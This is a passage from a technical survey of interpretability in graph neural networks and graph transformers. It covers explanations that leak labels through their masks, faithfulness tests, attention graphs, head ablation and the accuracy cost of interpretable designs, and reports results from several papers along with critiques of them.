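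The information bottleneck doesn't rule this solution out. If both labels are equally likely, keeping b reveals one bit about the label and one bit about the graph, and so does keeping a or c according to the label. The objective is therefore 1 − β in both cases. Miao and colleagues prove that the subgraph that determines the label maximises the objective, provided that the label also determines the subgraph, apart from independent noise. This example meets their condition, so the right explanation is one of the best solutions, but the theorem doesn't show that it is the only one.

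A penalty on size can even favour the wrong subgraph. If the penalty is β times the share of atoms kept, then in a molecule of 20 atoms it is 0.15β for keeping the three atoms of an NO₂ group and 0.05β for keeping one irrelevant atom as a signal.

Azzolin and colleagues prove in their 2026 paper that such solutions can reach the lowest possible loss for five models, including GSAT, GMT-lin and SMGNN, a model with a size penalty. Their proof assumes a scorer that gives only extreme scores and one irrelevant node per class that appears in every graph. Two equally good models can also use opposite codes, where the same node stands for one class in the first model and the other class in the second. Averaging over samples, as in GMT-sam, wouldn't remove a code like the one on the line a–b–c, because every sample is the same when the probabilities are all 0 or 1.

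Ordinary training sometimes finds these solutions. On the digits, SMGNN classified 87% of images correctly while highlighting the background, with an explanation AUC of 43%. GSAT classified 95% correctly and highlighted the digit itself, with an explanation AUC of 83%. On sentences, SMGNN picked out words that express emotion, but a model called DIR picked out punctuation and common words when Azzolin and colleagues restricted it to 10% of the nodes.

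### Why faithfulness tests miss it

The code on the line a–b–c passes several standard tests. Suppose b is 1, so the explanation is a:

- **Keep only the explanation:** a is the only node left, so the scorer keeps it again and the prediction stays the same. Fidelity− is zero, as it should be.
- **Remove the explanation:** c now has the highest score, so the prediction flips. Fidelity+ is as large as possible.
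- **Delete one edge:** a's score falls to 0 if it loses its edge to b, and c's rises to 0 if it loses its own. In both cases a still has the highest score, so the prediction stays the same.

The results are reversed when b is −1. Each test changes the graph in only one way, and none of these changes reveals that the scorer uses b.

To see how often this happens in trained networks, Azzolin and colleagues needed explanations that they knew to be unfaithful, so they deliberately trained models to display irrelevant parts of the graph. They then counted how many of these explanations each test rejected, with up to 50 altered graphs per explanation. The table gives the range in percent over GSAT, DIR and SMGNN:

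| Test | Red and blue nodes | Sentences | MUTAG | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the explanation (Fidelity−) | 12–32 | 8–51 | 21–70 | 65–93 |
| Remove the explanation (Fidelity+) | 15–27 | 9–44 | 4–5 | 38–58 |
| Replace the rest with part of another graph | 0–3 | 7–14 | 99 | 99 |
| Delete random edges outside the explanation | 0–11 | 4–14 | 70–75 | 99 |
| Extension Sufficiency Test | 48–49 | 49–62 | 94–97 | 100 |

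An ideal test would reject 100% of the explanations. No older test works well on all four datasets, and a test can reject nearly every explanation on one dataset and almost none on another. Chen and colleagues' measure, which varies the attention weights, is also unreliable here, rejecting between 5% and 50% of the explanations on the red and blue graphs. A prediction can be very sensitive to the mask because the mask contains the answer.

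Azzolin and colleagues' own measure, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), considers every graph between the explanation and the full input:

EST(R, G) = max over R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G of d(g(e(G)), g(e(G′)))

R is the explanation, e is the scorer, g is the classifier and d is a distance between predictions. The scorer runs again on each G′, so the test covers the whole model, not just the classifier. On the line a–b–c, one G′ contains a and c but not b. The model must give the same prediction for this G′ whether b was 1 or −1, so its prediction changes in one of the two cases. In a graph with 12 red nodes and 10 blue ones, restoring all the blue nodes but only half of the red ones makes blue the majority.

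Real graphs have too many intermediate graphs to try them all, so EST samples some. Taking more samples raised its rejection rate from about 50% to about 65%, while the other measures either didn't improve or levelled off at around 17%. EST can reject a faithful explanation because an altered graph is unlike the training data. It also can't detect irrelevant parts in an explanation that contains everything the model needs. An explanation with a low score therefore probably leaves nothing important out, but it may include parts that don't matter.

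### The smallest subgraph that keeps the label

Even without a hidden code, the training objective may lead to uninformative explanations. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) assume that the classifier gives the true label of any graph it receives, so it can't use an irrelevant node to encode a label. They also assume perfect accuracy and scores at the extremes of their range. They prove that, under these assumptions, GISST, GSAT and GMT reach their lowest loss exactly when they produce trivial explanations, which are the smallest subgraphs that get the same label as the full graph.

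Such explanations can fail to distinguish two different classifiers. Suppose one checks whether a graph has any edge, and the other checks whether every node has an edge. A triangle passes both checks. Any one of its edges, with its two end nodes, also passes both, so it is a trivial explanation for both classifiers, although the second had to check the triangle's third node.

The second classifier rejects a graph made of two joined nodes and one isolated node. Each of the three nodes is an equally good trivial explanation, because any node is isolated when taken on its own, although the obvious explanation is the node that is isolated in the full graph.

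A stricter alternative is the prime implicant explanation, a part of the graph that keeps the prediction the same no matter which other parts are restored, and from which nothing can be removed without losing this property. EST uses sampling to check whether the prediction stays the same in this way. For the second classifier, the triangle's prime implicant explanations have two edges, because if only one were kept, the third node could be restored without any edges, which would change the prediction.

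When the task is to detect a pattern such as an NO₂ group, Azzolin and colleagues prove that trivial explanations of positive graphs are also prime implicants. This holds because restoring other atoms can't remove the group. The result supports using self-explainable GNNs on many chemical tasks, but only if the classifier hasn't learned a code.

The paper also proves that a trivial explanation can have a faithfulness score of zero. When a graph has several edges, any one of them is enough to show that the graph has an edge, but deleting that one doesn't change the answer. Its necessity is therefore zero, and so is the score, which is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity. The explanation is still true, but it gives only one of several sufficient reasons, and the score is higher for explanations that give them all.

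### Explanations that change on a second pass

A model that computes edge scores from deep features may also give a different explanation when someone feeds its first explanation back into it. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, trace this to message passing. The first mask changes how much each node receives from its neighbours, which changes the node vectors and therefore the edge scores. Independent scores from raw features wouldn't change, because they don't depend on the neighbours.

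On BA-2Motifs, the edges whose scores changed were mainly unimportant ones. Tai and colleagues suggest that the model learns a stable signal for edges it scores as important and for some it scores as unimportant, while the scores of the remaining edges depend on their surroundings. They tested this by comparing the change in each edge's score with the changes around it. With a weak size penalty, the two were more strongly correlated for unimportant edges than for important ones. With a very strong penalty, the correlation for important edges was at least as strong as for unimportant ones, and SMGNN's accuracy fell from about 95–97% to 81%. These results fit the hypothesis, but they are only correlations and don't identify the signals.

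Their correction, Self-Denoising, lowers the score of any edge that changes:

m̃ = max(0, (1 − η |m₁ − m₂|) · m₁)

where m₁ and m₂ are the scores from the two passes and η sets the strength. With η = 1, an unstable edge that goes from 0.9 to 0.4 ends up at 0.45, while a stable edge that goes from 0.80 to 0.78 stays at 0.78. The stable edge now ranks first.

Self-Denoising raised the average explanation AUC in all 16 combinations of four models and four datasets, by up to 3.9 points. It added 4–6% to the computation, compared with about 400% for an existing method that combines five separately trained models. Its effect on Fidelity− was mixed, so the evidence is stronger for an improvement in explanation accuracy than for one in faithfulness.

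Consistency alone does not show that an explanation is faithful. On the line a–b–c, feeding the explanation a back into the model returns a, and feeding c back returns c. Both are consistent, but neither contains anything relevant to the task.

### Designs that block the leak, and their price

The safest way to prevent the mask from encoding the answer is to score each node from its own raw features, with independent gates and exact removal. However, the scorer then cannot use context from the rest of the graph.

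If the model has no global shortcut, limiting the scorer to a few layers means that a node's score can carry information only from nearby nodes, but one layer was enough for the code to work on the line a–b–c. Showing the neighbourhood that each score depends on would have revealed b in that example. However, that neighbourhood grows quickly with each layer, and the decision to drop a node can also carry information.

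Forcing the model to keep a fixed share of the graph doesn't prevent the leak if the share is small. When Azzolin and colleagues reduced DIR's share from 50% to 1% on the red and blue graphs, its accuracy fell by only about 2 points, to 98%, and its explanations included the irrelevant green and violet nodes. A larger share makes a code less useful but adds irrelevant nodes to the explanation. Weak size penalties also leave irrelevant edges in the explanation. Tai and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which choosing the penalty by validation accuracy made it too weak to remove them.

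Another option is to train the classifier on whole graphs and freeze it before training the scorer. This prevents the two networks from developing a code together, but the frozen classifier must then classify subgraphs unlike its training data, and the scorer can still learn to exploit its errors. Miao and colleagues saw signs of this in PGExplainer and GraphMask, which explain a frozen GNN. On MUTAG, both methods produced good explanations in the first 5 to 10 rounds of training, but the explanations then became much worse even as the loss kept falling. Choosing when to stop training therefore requires knowing the correct explanations.

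Prime implicant explanations would exclude the code by definition, because restoring the relevant nodes in the wrong combination would change the prediction. But the time needed to find these explanations generally grows exponentially with input size, and the explanations can be very large. For the classifier that checks whether every node has an edge, the explanation for a graph of 100 nodes must include at least 50 edges.

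To avoid this drawback, the 2025 paper by Azzolin and colleagues proposes dual-channel GNNs, which combine a self-explainable GNN with a simple, readable rule that ignores the edges. In that task, for instance, a rule that compares the numbers of red and blue nodes would leave the GNN with nothing to encode. On three synthetic and five real datasets, the combination matched or outperformed ordinary self-explainable GNNs. The rule removes one reason a GNN might learn a code, but the GNN can still learn one when the label depends on the graph's structure.

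## Attention between all pairs of nodes in graph transformers

Message passing spreads information one hop per layer, so a weight in an early layer of a GNN refers at most to a small neighbourhood. A graph transformer removes that limit, because every node can attend to every other node whether or not an edge joins them. The usual weights are

α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

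where the query q_i and the key k_j come from multiplying the current vectors of nodes i and j by learned matrices, d is the number of entries in each, and the sum runs over all nodes in the graph. The weight multiplies a third vector, node j's value. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *X-LogSMask*, prove that such a layer is one step of message passing on a graph with an edge between every pair of nodes.

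Attention between all pairs of nodes can make first-layer weights easier to interpret than in a GAT. A weight on a node ten hops away multiplies that node's own features, which in a GAT would arrive only after ten rounds of mixing. But from the second layer on, every vector can contain information from the entire graph. Suppose a graph has 100 nodes, all weights are equal, and each layer adds half of a node's old vector to half of the average over all nodes. The node's own share of its vector is 0.51 after one layer, 0.26 after two and 0.13 after three, and the other 99 nodes supply the rest in equal parts. A reader can often still trace a deep weight in a GNN to a region of the graph. Graph transformers are the hardest case for interpreting deep weights because that region is the whole graph after a single layer.

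### What the first layer's vectors contain

All-pairs attention doesn't use the graph's edges, so designers have to supply the graph's structure in some other way. Their method determines whether even the first layer's weights refer to single nodes.

One way is to add the structure to the node features. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* describes encodings that record a node's degree or the pattern of short walks from it. One such feature is the probability that a random walk returns to its starting node after three steps. This is 1/4 for a node in a separate triangle and 0 for a node in a separate square, so a first-layer weight can distinguish the triangle from the square, which degrees alone don't allow. But this probability describes all three nodes of the triangle and their edges, even though it is stored as a feature of one node.

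Such encodings can also carry much of the information the model uses. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) traced the predictions of image transformers back to their inputs. Maps built only from the part of each prediction traced to the positional encodings were about as good as those from a standard method. This finding would need to be tested on graphs, but it is a reason not to attribute a first-layer weight to a node's features alone.

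Graph transformers can also add the graph's structure to the attention scores. Graphormer, an early example, adds a term that depends on the shortest path between two nodes. The attention weight then depends on the graph, but in the first layer it can still multiply a vector that holds only one node's features.

Many designs pass information between nodes before or alongside the attention step. GraphGPS, which *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* calls the de facto standard, combines encodings with a message-passing branch. *Probing Graph Neural Network Activation Patterns Through Graph Topology* (2026) describes this branch as running in parallel with the attention. Two neighbours can therefore exchange a lot of information even if the attention weight between them is close to zero.

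Li and colleagues' own design makes it possible to use attention in the first layer only. They add the logarithm of a normalised adjacency matrix to the scores and give each head a different power of that matrix, so one head covers direct neighbours, another covers two hops, and so on. A one-layer version can therefore attend to distant nodes without mixing their features first. It matched the full model on two of the seven whole-graph classification datasets, though it was about five points less accurate on one protein dataset. Li and colleagues present pictures of the attention as evidence that it is interpretable, but they don't test whether removing the highlighted nodes changes the predictions.

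### Attention graphs

Most graph transformers have several layers, so their weights need combining. El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, average the attention matrices of all heads in a layer and then multiply the results across layers:

A_agg = A_2 A_1

El and colleagues call the resulting matrix an attention graph and study it as a network in its own right.

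The method resembles attention rollout but omits the added identity matrix, even though the transformers have residual connections. After two layers of equal attention in a graph of 5,201 nodes, a node's entry for itself would be 0.0002 in the attention graph and about 0.25 with rollout. An attention graph can therefore show how nodes exchange information, but it greatly understates how much of its own information each node keeps.

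El and colleagues trained four variants of the same transformer, with one or two layers and one or two heads:

| Variant | Nodes attend to | Attention weights | Resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, constant | Neighbours | Fixed by the nodes' degrees | GCN |
| Sparse, learned | Neighbours | Learned | GAT |
| Dense, biased | All nodes | Learned, with 1/distance added to the score | Graphormer |
| Dense, unbiased | All nodes | Learned | Ordinary transformer |

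They used seven datasets in which the task is to label nodes. In the citation networks Cora and Citeseer, most neighbours share a label. In two networks of Wikipedia articles (Chameleon and Squirrel) and three of university web pages (Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin), most neighbours have different labels.

To compare attention with the input graph, they kept only the largest entries of each attention graph, about as many as the input graph has edges, and calculated the F1 score between the two sets. These are the results for the dense variants with two layers and two heads:

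| Dataset | F1 with input graph (%), biased | F1 with input graph (%), unbiased | Accuracy (%), biased | Accuracy (%), unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 37.9 | 0.3 | 86 | 69 |
| Citeseer | 39.0 | 0.1 | 74 | 69 |
| Chameleon | 34.0 | 0.4 | 63 | 50 |
| Squirrel | 50.1 | 0.5 | 44 | 36 |
| Cornell | 49.0 | 1.0 | 62 | 70 |
| Texas | 47.1 | 3.0 | 75 | 77 |
| Wisconsin | 41.1 | 1.5 | 78 | 81 |

Picking the same number of node pairs at random would give an F1 score of roughly 0.1% to 1%, so the unbiased variant's attention hardly matches the edges. On average, a non-neighbour received between 0.55 and 1.28 times as much attention as a neighbour. A node in Cora has about four neighbours among 2,708 papers, so more than 99% of its attention goes outside its neighbourhood.

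El and colleagues conclude that transformers free to learn their own structure don't recover the input graph. This is true of these models but less surprising than it sounds, because the unbiased variant's equations contain no edges and El and colleagues mention no positional encodings. That variant could therefore match the graph only as far as the node features predict which nodes are connected. The biased variant scores higher partly because the edges determine its bias.

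El and colleagues also found that models with similar accuracy can route information differently. In the biased variant, nodes attended mostly to themselves, while in the unbiased one, a few "reference nodes" received high attention from all the others. The researchers suggest that the unbiased model classifies each node by comparing it with these reference nodes.

Accuracy is similar only on the three university networks. These have 183 to 251 nodes, so the smallest test set has just 55 pages, and each page in it counts for almost two percentage points. On the other four datasets, the unbiased variant was 5 to 17 points worse in the table above. Still, the difference in attention is far too large to be noise, so we can't infer from good accuracy which attention pattern a model has learned.

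The interpretation of those patterns is much less certain. The bias formula divides by zero for a node's distance to itself, so some of the self-attention may come from how the code handles that case. The reference nodes appear as vertical stripes in the attention graph, and the stripes are more pronounced with two layers. Multiplying attention matrices gives a matrix with more similar rows, as Biccari and colleagues warned about rollout, and similar rows produce vertical stripes whether or not the model compares anything.

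The stripes may also depend on the scoring function, which is a dot product in El and colleagues' models. *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?* (2026) studies attention sinks, which are single positions that attract a large share of the attention and are common in language models. The graph transformer GRIT rarely formed sinks on molecules, but did so far more often when dot products replaced its own scoring function.

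Most importantly, nobody removed the reference nodes to see whether the predictions changed. The unbiased variant scored 69% on Cora with one or two layers and one or two heads. That score is also consistent with a model that hardly uses attention and labels each paper mainly from its own words, which the residual connection preserves.

### Removing attention heads

Chakraborty and Minary supply the kind of intervention that attention graphs lack. Chakraborty and Minary (2025), in *DARTS-GT*, set the output of one attention head to zero, leave the rest of the trained network alone, and measure the change in its error on a given graph:

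δ = loss without the head − loss with the head

If removing a head raises the error from 0.25 to 0.40, δ is 0.15 and the head was helping. A negative δ means the head was making the prediction worse. Because δ depends on the correct answer, it can be zero even when removing a head changes the prediction. For example, if the true value is 10 and the prediction moves from 11 to 9, the error is 1 both times.

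They used this measure to test whether heads with concentrated attention matter more. For each head, they summed the attention each node received and took the entropy of these totals, which is low when a few nodes receive most of the attention. Then, for each test graph, they calculated the rank correlation between entropy and δ across heads. They ran this test with their own model, DARTS-GT, on Peptides-Struct, a collection of short protein chains with about 151 atoms each.

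The median correlation was 0.167, with a standard deviation of 0.437 and values from −1 to 1. As the correlation is defined, a positive value means that heads with spread-out attention had slightly larger effects, although Chakraborty and Minary describe the opposite relationship. Either way, the correlation is too weak to use.

They also take the wide spread to mean that the relationship differs fundamentally from graph to graph. This is harder to establish because each correlation covers only the heads of one network. With eight heads, for instance, correlations between unrelated rankings would have a standard deviation of 0.38. The result also comes from one model on one dataset. In DARTS-GT the keys and values come from a GNN, so even the first-layer attention weights multiply vectors that already mix information from different nodes.

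A picture of a head's attention can be a poor guide to the head's effect, as one peptide with 209 atoms shows. Each column in the picture is an atom, and brighter colours mean more attention. An atom receives a total of 1 on average. In GraphGPS, the head with the largest effect (δ = 0.317) gave one atom a total of 17.9 and the next only 2.2, so its picture was almost entirely dark. Another head had a colourful picture but about a third of the effect (0.113). In a standard graph transformer, by contrast, the head with the largest effect (0.262) spread its attention widely, while a head that gave a single atom 13.1 had a smaller effect (0.188).

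The heads that matter also tend to highlight different nodes. For each graph, Chakraborty and Minary took the three heads with the largest δ, found the 10% of nodes that received the most attention from each, and calculated the average Jaccard index between these sets. The median on Peptides-Struct was 0.07 for the standard transformer, 0.09 for GraphGPS and 0.13 for DARTS-GT. Two random sets of that size would score about 0.05. Averaging the heads, as attention graphs do, therefore combines attention patterns that overlap little.

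High attention weights don't always indicate importance in language models either. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports that, in early experiments that removed heads, the heads with the highest average attention weights weren't necessarily the most important for the task.

A plot of a head's attention weights can show which nodes the head attends to, but not whether the prediction depends on that attention. Removing the head tests whether the prediction depends on the head as a whole, which helps to decide which plots are worth examining. It doesn't show whether the prediction depends on the highlighted nodes, because it removes the head's values along with its weights. Testing the nodes requires a further experiment, such as masking their input features.

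### When later layers match known facts better

Attention can become more informative with depth, at least about biology, even though mixing alone should make it less so. This happens in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Geneformer isn't a GNN and receives no graph. Its input is a list of a cell's genes ranked by activity, and every gene can attend to every other.

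*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compared the attention in each of the model's 18 layers with a database of known regulatory links, in which one gene's product switches another gene on or off. On 497 human brain cells, the AUC was highest at layer 13 (the fourteenth layer, since numbering starts at 0), at 0.694. Layers 5, 6 and 8 were near chance, with AUCs of 0.532, 0.513 and 0.529. Pooling all layers gave an AUC of 0.543, lower than that of 15 of the 18 individual layers.

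The pattern depends on the cells and on the kind of link. The table adds results for K562, a line of leukaemia cells, including known interactions between proteins:

| Layer | Regulation, brain cells | Regulation, K562 | Protein interactions, K562 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.552 | 0.558 | 0.640 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.691 | 0.517 |
| 4 | 0.610 | 0.686 | 0.546 |
| 8 | 0.529 | 0.631 | 0.530 |
| 13 | 0.694 | 0.708 | 0.574 |
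| 15 | 0.631 | 0.750 | 0.525 |
| 17 | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.485 |

In K562, layer 1 matched the regulatory links almost as well as layer 13, and the protein interactions were clearest at layer 0. Later layers were better for regulation overall, but the improvement was not steady.

These scores measure how well attention matches the regulatory links in a database, so they don't conflict with the objection to deep weights. A regulatory link is a general fact about two genes, and the database lists the same links for every cell, but an explanation has to identify what produced one particular output. By layer 13, a gene's vector can contain information about every other gene in the cell. This context may be why the attention resembles regulation, but it also means that a large weight between two genes can depend on many others.

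Kendiukhov tested whether the match was useful for prediction, using experiments that suppress one gene and record which others change. Layer 13's attention identified the affected genes with an AUC of 0.704, compared with 0.703 for simple correlations between genes. The AUC was 0.881 using only how much each gene's activity varied from cell to cell, which involves no pairs of genes. Adding attention to a model that already had such single-gene statistics didn't improve its predictions.

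He then removed the heads that best matched the known regulatory links. Removing the top 50 of 324 lowered the AUC only from 0.704 to 0.701, which wasn't significant, while removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. He concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones. The evidence for this is weak, since removing 50 random heads had no significant effect either. The baseline of 0.704 is also the score of layer 13's attention. If he measured that attention after each removal, changes to later layers couldn't have affected the result, which would explain why removing every head in layer 14 didn't change the AUC at all.

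As a check on the method, Kendiukhov replaced attention weights with equal ones. Doing this in the heads that best match the database changed Geneformer's output 23 times as much as doing it in random heads. Those heads may therefore matter a great deal to the model's own predictions, even though their weights add nothing to a forecast of the gene experiments. Neither result could be inferred from how well the heads match the database.

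## What interpretable attention costs in computation and accuracy

Making attention easier to interpret can increase computation, reduce accuracy, or both, and improving one often worsens the other. Applying attention to raw features can reduce the computation a network needs but may also make it less accurate. A separate network that computes better weights can restore the accuracy, but it can also add as much computation as pooling removed.

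### The cost of a layer and the saving from pooling

Galron, Sinai and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Learning from Historical Activations in Graph Neural Networks* that L message-passing layers take roughly L(ED + ND²) operations, where E is the number of edges, N the number of nodes and D the number of features per node. In each layer, adding up the neighbours' vectors takes about ED operations, and multiplying every node's vector by a learned matrix takes about ND².

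For a molecule with 30 atoms, 32 bonds (64 edges, counting both directions) and 64 features per atom, the edge term is 4,096 operations and the matrix multiplication is 122,880. The matrix multiplication dominates, so the number of operations is nearly proportional to the number of nodes. Attention between all pairs of nodes adds about N²D operations. That is 57,600 for this molecule, but for a graph of 3,000 nodes it is 576 million, compared with 12 million for the matrix multiplication.

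Suppose a network has three equal layers, each layer costs 1 unit on the full graph, and pooling keeps 30% of the nodes:

| Where pooling happens | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the input | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| After layer 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| No pooling | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In a three-layer network, pooling that keeps 30% of the nodes saves 70% of the computation when applied at the input and 23% when applied after the second layer. The difference is larger when all-pairs attention accounts for most of the computation, because 30% of the nodes form only 9% of the pairs. The total is then 0.27 times the computation of one layer on the full graph with pooling at the input, and 2.09 times with pooling after the second layer.

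These totals leave out the computation of the attention weights. Leaving it out is reasonable for a projection onto a learned vector, which needs only about ND operations, but not for a GNN that first runs over the full graph. With a one-layer GNN scorer of the same width, pooling at the input takes 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 units. A two-layer scorer raises this to 2.9, which removes almost all of the saving, and a three-layer scorer raises it to 3.9, more than not pooling at all. Graph Stochastic Attention runs its whole GNN twice and keeps every node, so a three-layer version takes about 6 units.

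A scorer with narrower vectors avoids most of this extra computation. If its vectors are a quarter as wide, each matrix multiplication takes a sixteenth of the computation, so three layers add about 0.19 units and the total is 1.09.

Dropping nodes can also lower accuracy. Galron and colleagues list results for many pooling methods, all using a three-layer GCN, on four collections of molecules. Top-k pooling's prediction AUC was 0.5 to 5.7 points lower than that of a GCN that kept every node, and SAGPool's was 0.5 to 3.9 points lower. These molecules have only 19 to 26 atoms on average, so there was little computation to save.

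### Why restricted models can lose accuracy

A score computed at layer 0 uses only a node's own raw features, which may be noisy, and cannot use an average over its neighbours. Suppose important nodes have a feature of 1, unimportant ones have 0, and each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Ranking nodes by this feature gives an AUC of 76%. If each node has eight neighbours of its own kind, averaging all nine measurements cuts the noise to a third and raises the AUC to 98%.

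Context can matter even without noise, as it does for recognising an NO₂ group. If the network selects nodes at the input, the nodes it keeps can still exchange messages in later layers, so it loses only the context from the dropped nodes. Encoding every part in isolation also removes the context that the kept parts give each other.

### Image regions encoded in isolation

*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) measured how much the accuracy of image classifiers can depend on context from other parts of the image. It examined vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let every patch attend to every other. Some of these classifiers explain a prediction by crediting evidence to regions, such as a bird's wing. But after a few rounds of attention, the vectors at the wing also contain information from the rest of the image.

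Tomczyk and colleagues tested six existing classifiers, including one by Zhu and colleagues. They ran each explained region through the network with all other patches absent, first with the trained weights unchanged and then after retraining the last layers under the same restriction. The table gives accuracy in percent on photographs of 200 bird species:

| Classifier | Original | Isolated | Isolated and retrained |
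|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 89.2 | 56.6 | 80.3 |
| SOP | 80.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 |

SOP is the exception because it already encodes its groups of features separately. The other five classifiers lost at least 32 points, and retraining recovered only part of the loss. A second test replaced a region's pixels with a plain colour, a blur or noise. In those five classifiers, 62% to 108% of the evidence credited to the region remained, so most of it must have come from outside the region.

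The size of the regions explains some of the collapse. ProtoViT's regions cover only 16% of the image on average, and with larger regions its retrained accuracy rose from 15.4% to 44.8%. Retraining more blocks didn't help in the one case that Tomczyk and colleagues tried. Zhu and colleagues' network reached 76.8% with all 12 blocks retrained, less than with only the last four retrained.

The retrained figures are hard to interpret, though, because retraining can improve a network for reasons unrelated to isolation. On photographs of aircraft, PDiscoFormer scored 50.6% before isolated retraining and 84.7% after it. Isolation removes information, so the gain must come from the extra training.

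Tomczyk and colleagues give a cleaner estimate by training their own classifier, IsoPartFormer, with and without isolation. It divides the object into six parts and encodes each part alone and each of the 15 pairs of parts. The final score is the exact sum of the part and pair terms. On birds, aircraft and cars, isolation lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 points. However, the contribution computed for a part predicted the effect of removing that part with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the other classifiers.

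The pairs add computation. Each part belongs to five pairs, so its patches pass through the last four of the network's 40 blocks six times instead of once. The pair terms raised accuracy by 0.8 points overall and by 2.9 points on the quarter of images with the most ambiguous parts, so recovering some of the lost context was worth the extra computation.

The result applies most directly to graph transformers, which also mix all their inputs in every layer. A GNN with two or three layers mixes its inputs much less, and isolating a subgraph of several connected nodes keeps the edges between them. The loss of accuracy will also depend on the task. Isolating single nodes causes no loss when the task is to count green nodes, but the loss can be total when the label depends on the graph's structure.

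Pair terms wouldn't always solve that problem either. A six-node ring has six joined pairs and nine unjoined pairs, and so does a graph made of two separate triangles. If all nodes have the same features, a sum of terms that each depend only on one node, or on one pair and whether an edge joins it, is the same for both graphs. Message passing with suitable extra features could distinguish them, but Tomczyk and colleagues avoid message passing because it would bring back the mixing.

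### Graph neural additive networks

Other designs report little or no loss of accuracy on graphs. Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach (2024), in *The Intelligible and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks*, replace message passing with a sum of separate contributions. Their model, GNAN, computes entry k of node i's vector as

h_ik = Σ_j ρ(1 / (1 + dist(j, i))) · f_k(x_jk) / n_ij

Here dist(j, i) is the number of steps between nodes j and i, and n_ij is the number of nodes at that same distance from i. Each feature has its own small neural network f_k, and another small neural network, ρ, weights distances. For a whole graph, the model adds up every entry of every node vector and applies a final function such as a sigmoid.

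Suppose f leaves the features 1, 2 and 5 on the line a–b–c unchanged, and ρ gives weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 to distances of zero, one and two. Node a's vector is 1 + 0.5×2 + 0.1×5 = 2.5, b's is 2 + 0.5×(1 + 5)/2 = 3.5 and c's is 6.1. Their total, 12.1, is exactly the sum of the contributions from each node's feature, which are 1.35 from a's, 4 from b's and 6.75 from c's. Plots of ρ and the functions f_k, together with a constant, describe the entire model.

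Even a node's exact contribution doesn't show how much deleting it would change the total, because deletion also changes the distances between other nodes. If ρ gives unconnected nodes a weight of zero, deleting b lowers the total by 6.1, from 12.1 to 6, although b's contribution is 4.

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues compared GNAN with six other networks on 13 tasks, and GNAN ranked first or second on nine. Many of the differences in score were within the variation between runs. On a graph of 169,343 papers, for example, GNAN scored 74.1% and GATv2 74.0%, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 2.1. The clearest loss was on NCI1, a set of chemical compounds, where GNAN scored 76.9% and a graph transformer 80.5%.

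Bechler-Speicher and colleagues acknowledge that GNAN has limited capacity. They suggest it does well because some real graph problems are simpler than expected, since even linear GNNs are accurate on several of them. GNAN's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do on tasks that need context. GNAN gives a nitrogen atom the same value of f whether or not it is bonded to two oxygens, and the version trained on mutagenic molecules gave nitrogen a slightly protective effect.

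GNAN also becomes harder to read as features are added. For PubMed, a citation network with 500 word features and three classes, it needs 1,500 curves for the features alone. GNAN has the same computational difficulty as all-pairs attention because it uses the distance between every pair of nodes. A full matrix of distance weights for PubMed's 19,717 papers has 389 million entries per class.

### Concept Graph Convolutions

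Magister and Liò keep message passing but make the vectors easier to interpret. After each layer, a scaled softmax pushes every node's vector towards one of a set of clusters, called concepts, such as "bottom of a house". The next layer mixes the concept vectors with ordinary ones, or uses the concept vectors alone in a "pure" version. It weights each edge by

w_ij = (1 − γ) Ã_ij + γ α_ij

where Ã_ij is the fixed weight that a GCN would use, α_ij is an attention weight computed from the two nodes' concepts, and γ is a learned number between 0 and 1.

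The table gives accuracy in percent on some of their 11 datasets:

| Dataset | Concept convolution | Pure version | GCN | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 98.9 | 98.7 | 96.9 | 47.1 |
| BA-Community | 69.6 | 82.7 | 70.6 | 65.9 |
| Grid-House | 55.4 | 55.5 | 63.0 | 50.0 |
| Mutagenicity | 77.4 | 77.7 | 75.6 | 76.6 |
| Reddit-Binary | 87.6 | 84.8 | 73.0 | 48.1 |

Magister and Liò write that their layer beats both baselines on every synthetic dataset, but the GCN did better on Grid-House and very slightly better on two others. The comparison with the GAT shows little, because in most of the synthetic datasets every node has the same features. A GAT takes weighted averages, and any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, so its attention can't detect structure. Magister and Liò also added the softmax to the GCN and GAT to extract concepts from them. If that step reduces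 accuracy, the baselines are weaker than ordinary GCNs and GATs, and the new layer may be less accurate than those.

Magister and Liò advise caution with attention weights when γ is low, as it often was in their experiments. A penalty in the loss pulled γ towards 0.8, but on four of the five node-labelling datasets it stayed below 0.4 in most layers. In one example from the pure version, for a node in a house, γ was 0.10, so attention supplied only a tenth of the mixture and the fixed weights supplied the rest. The attention weights still looked informative, because the node gave its three neighbours weights of 0.48, 0.34 and 0.18, and the two largest went to neighbours in the same house.

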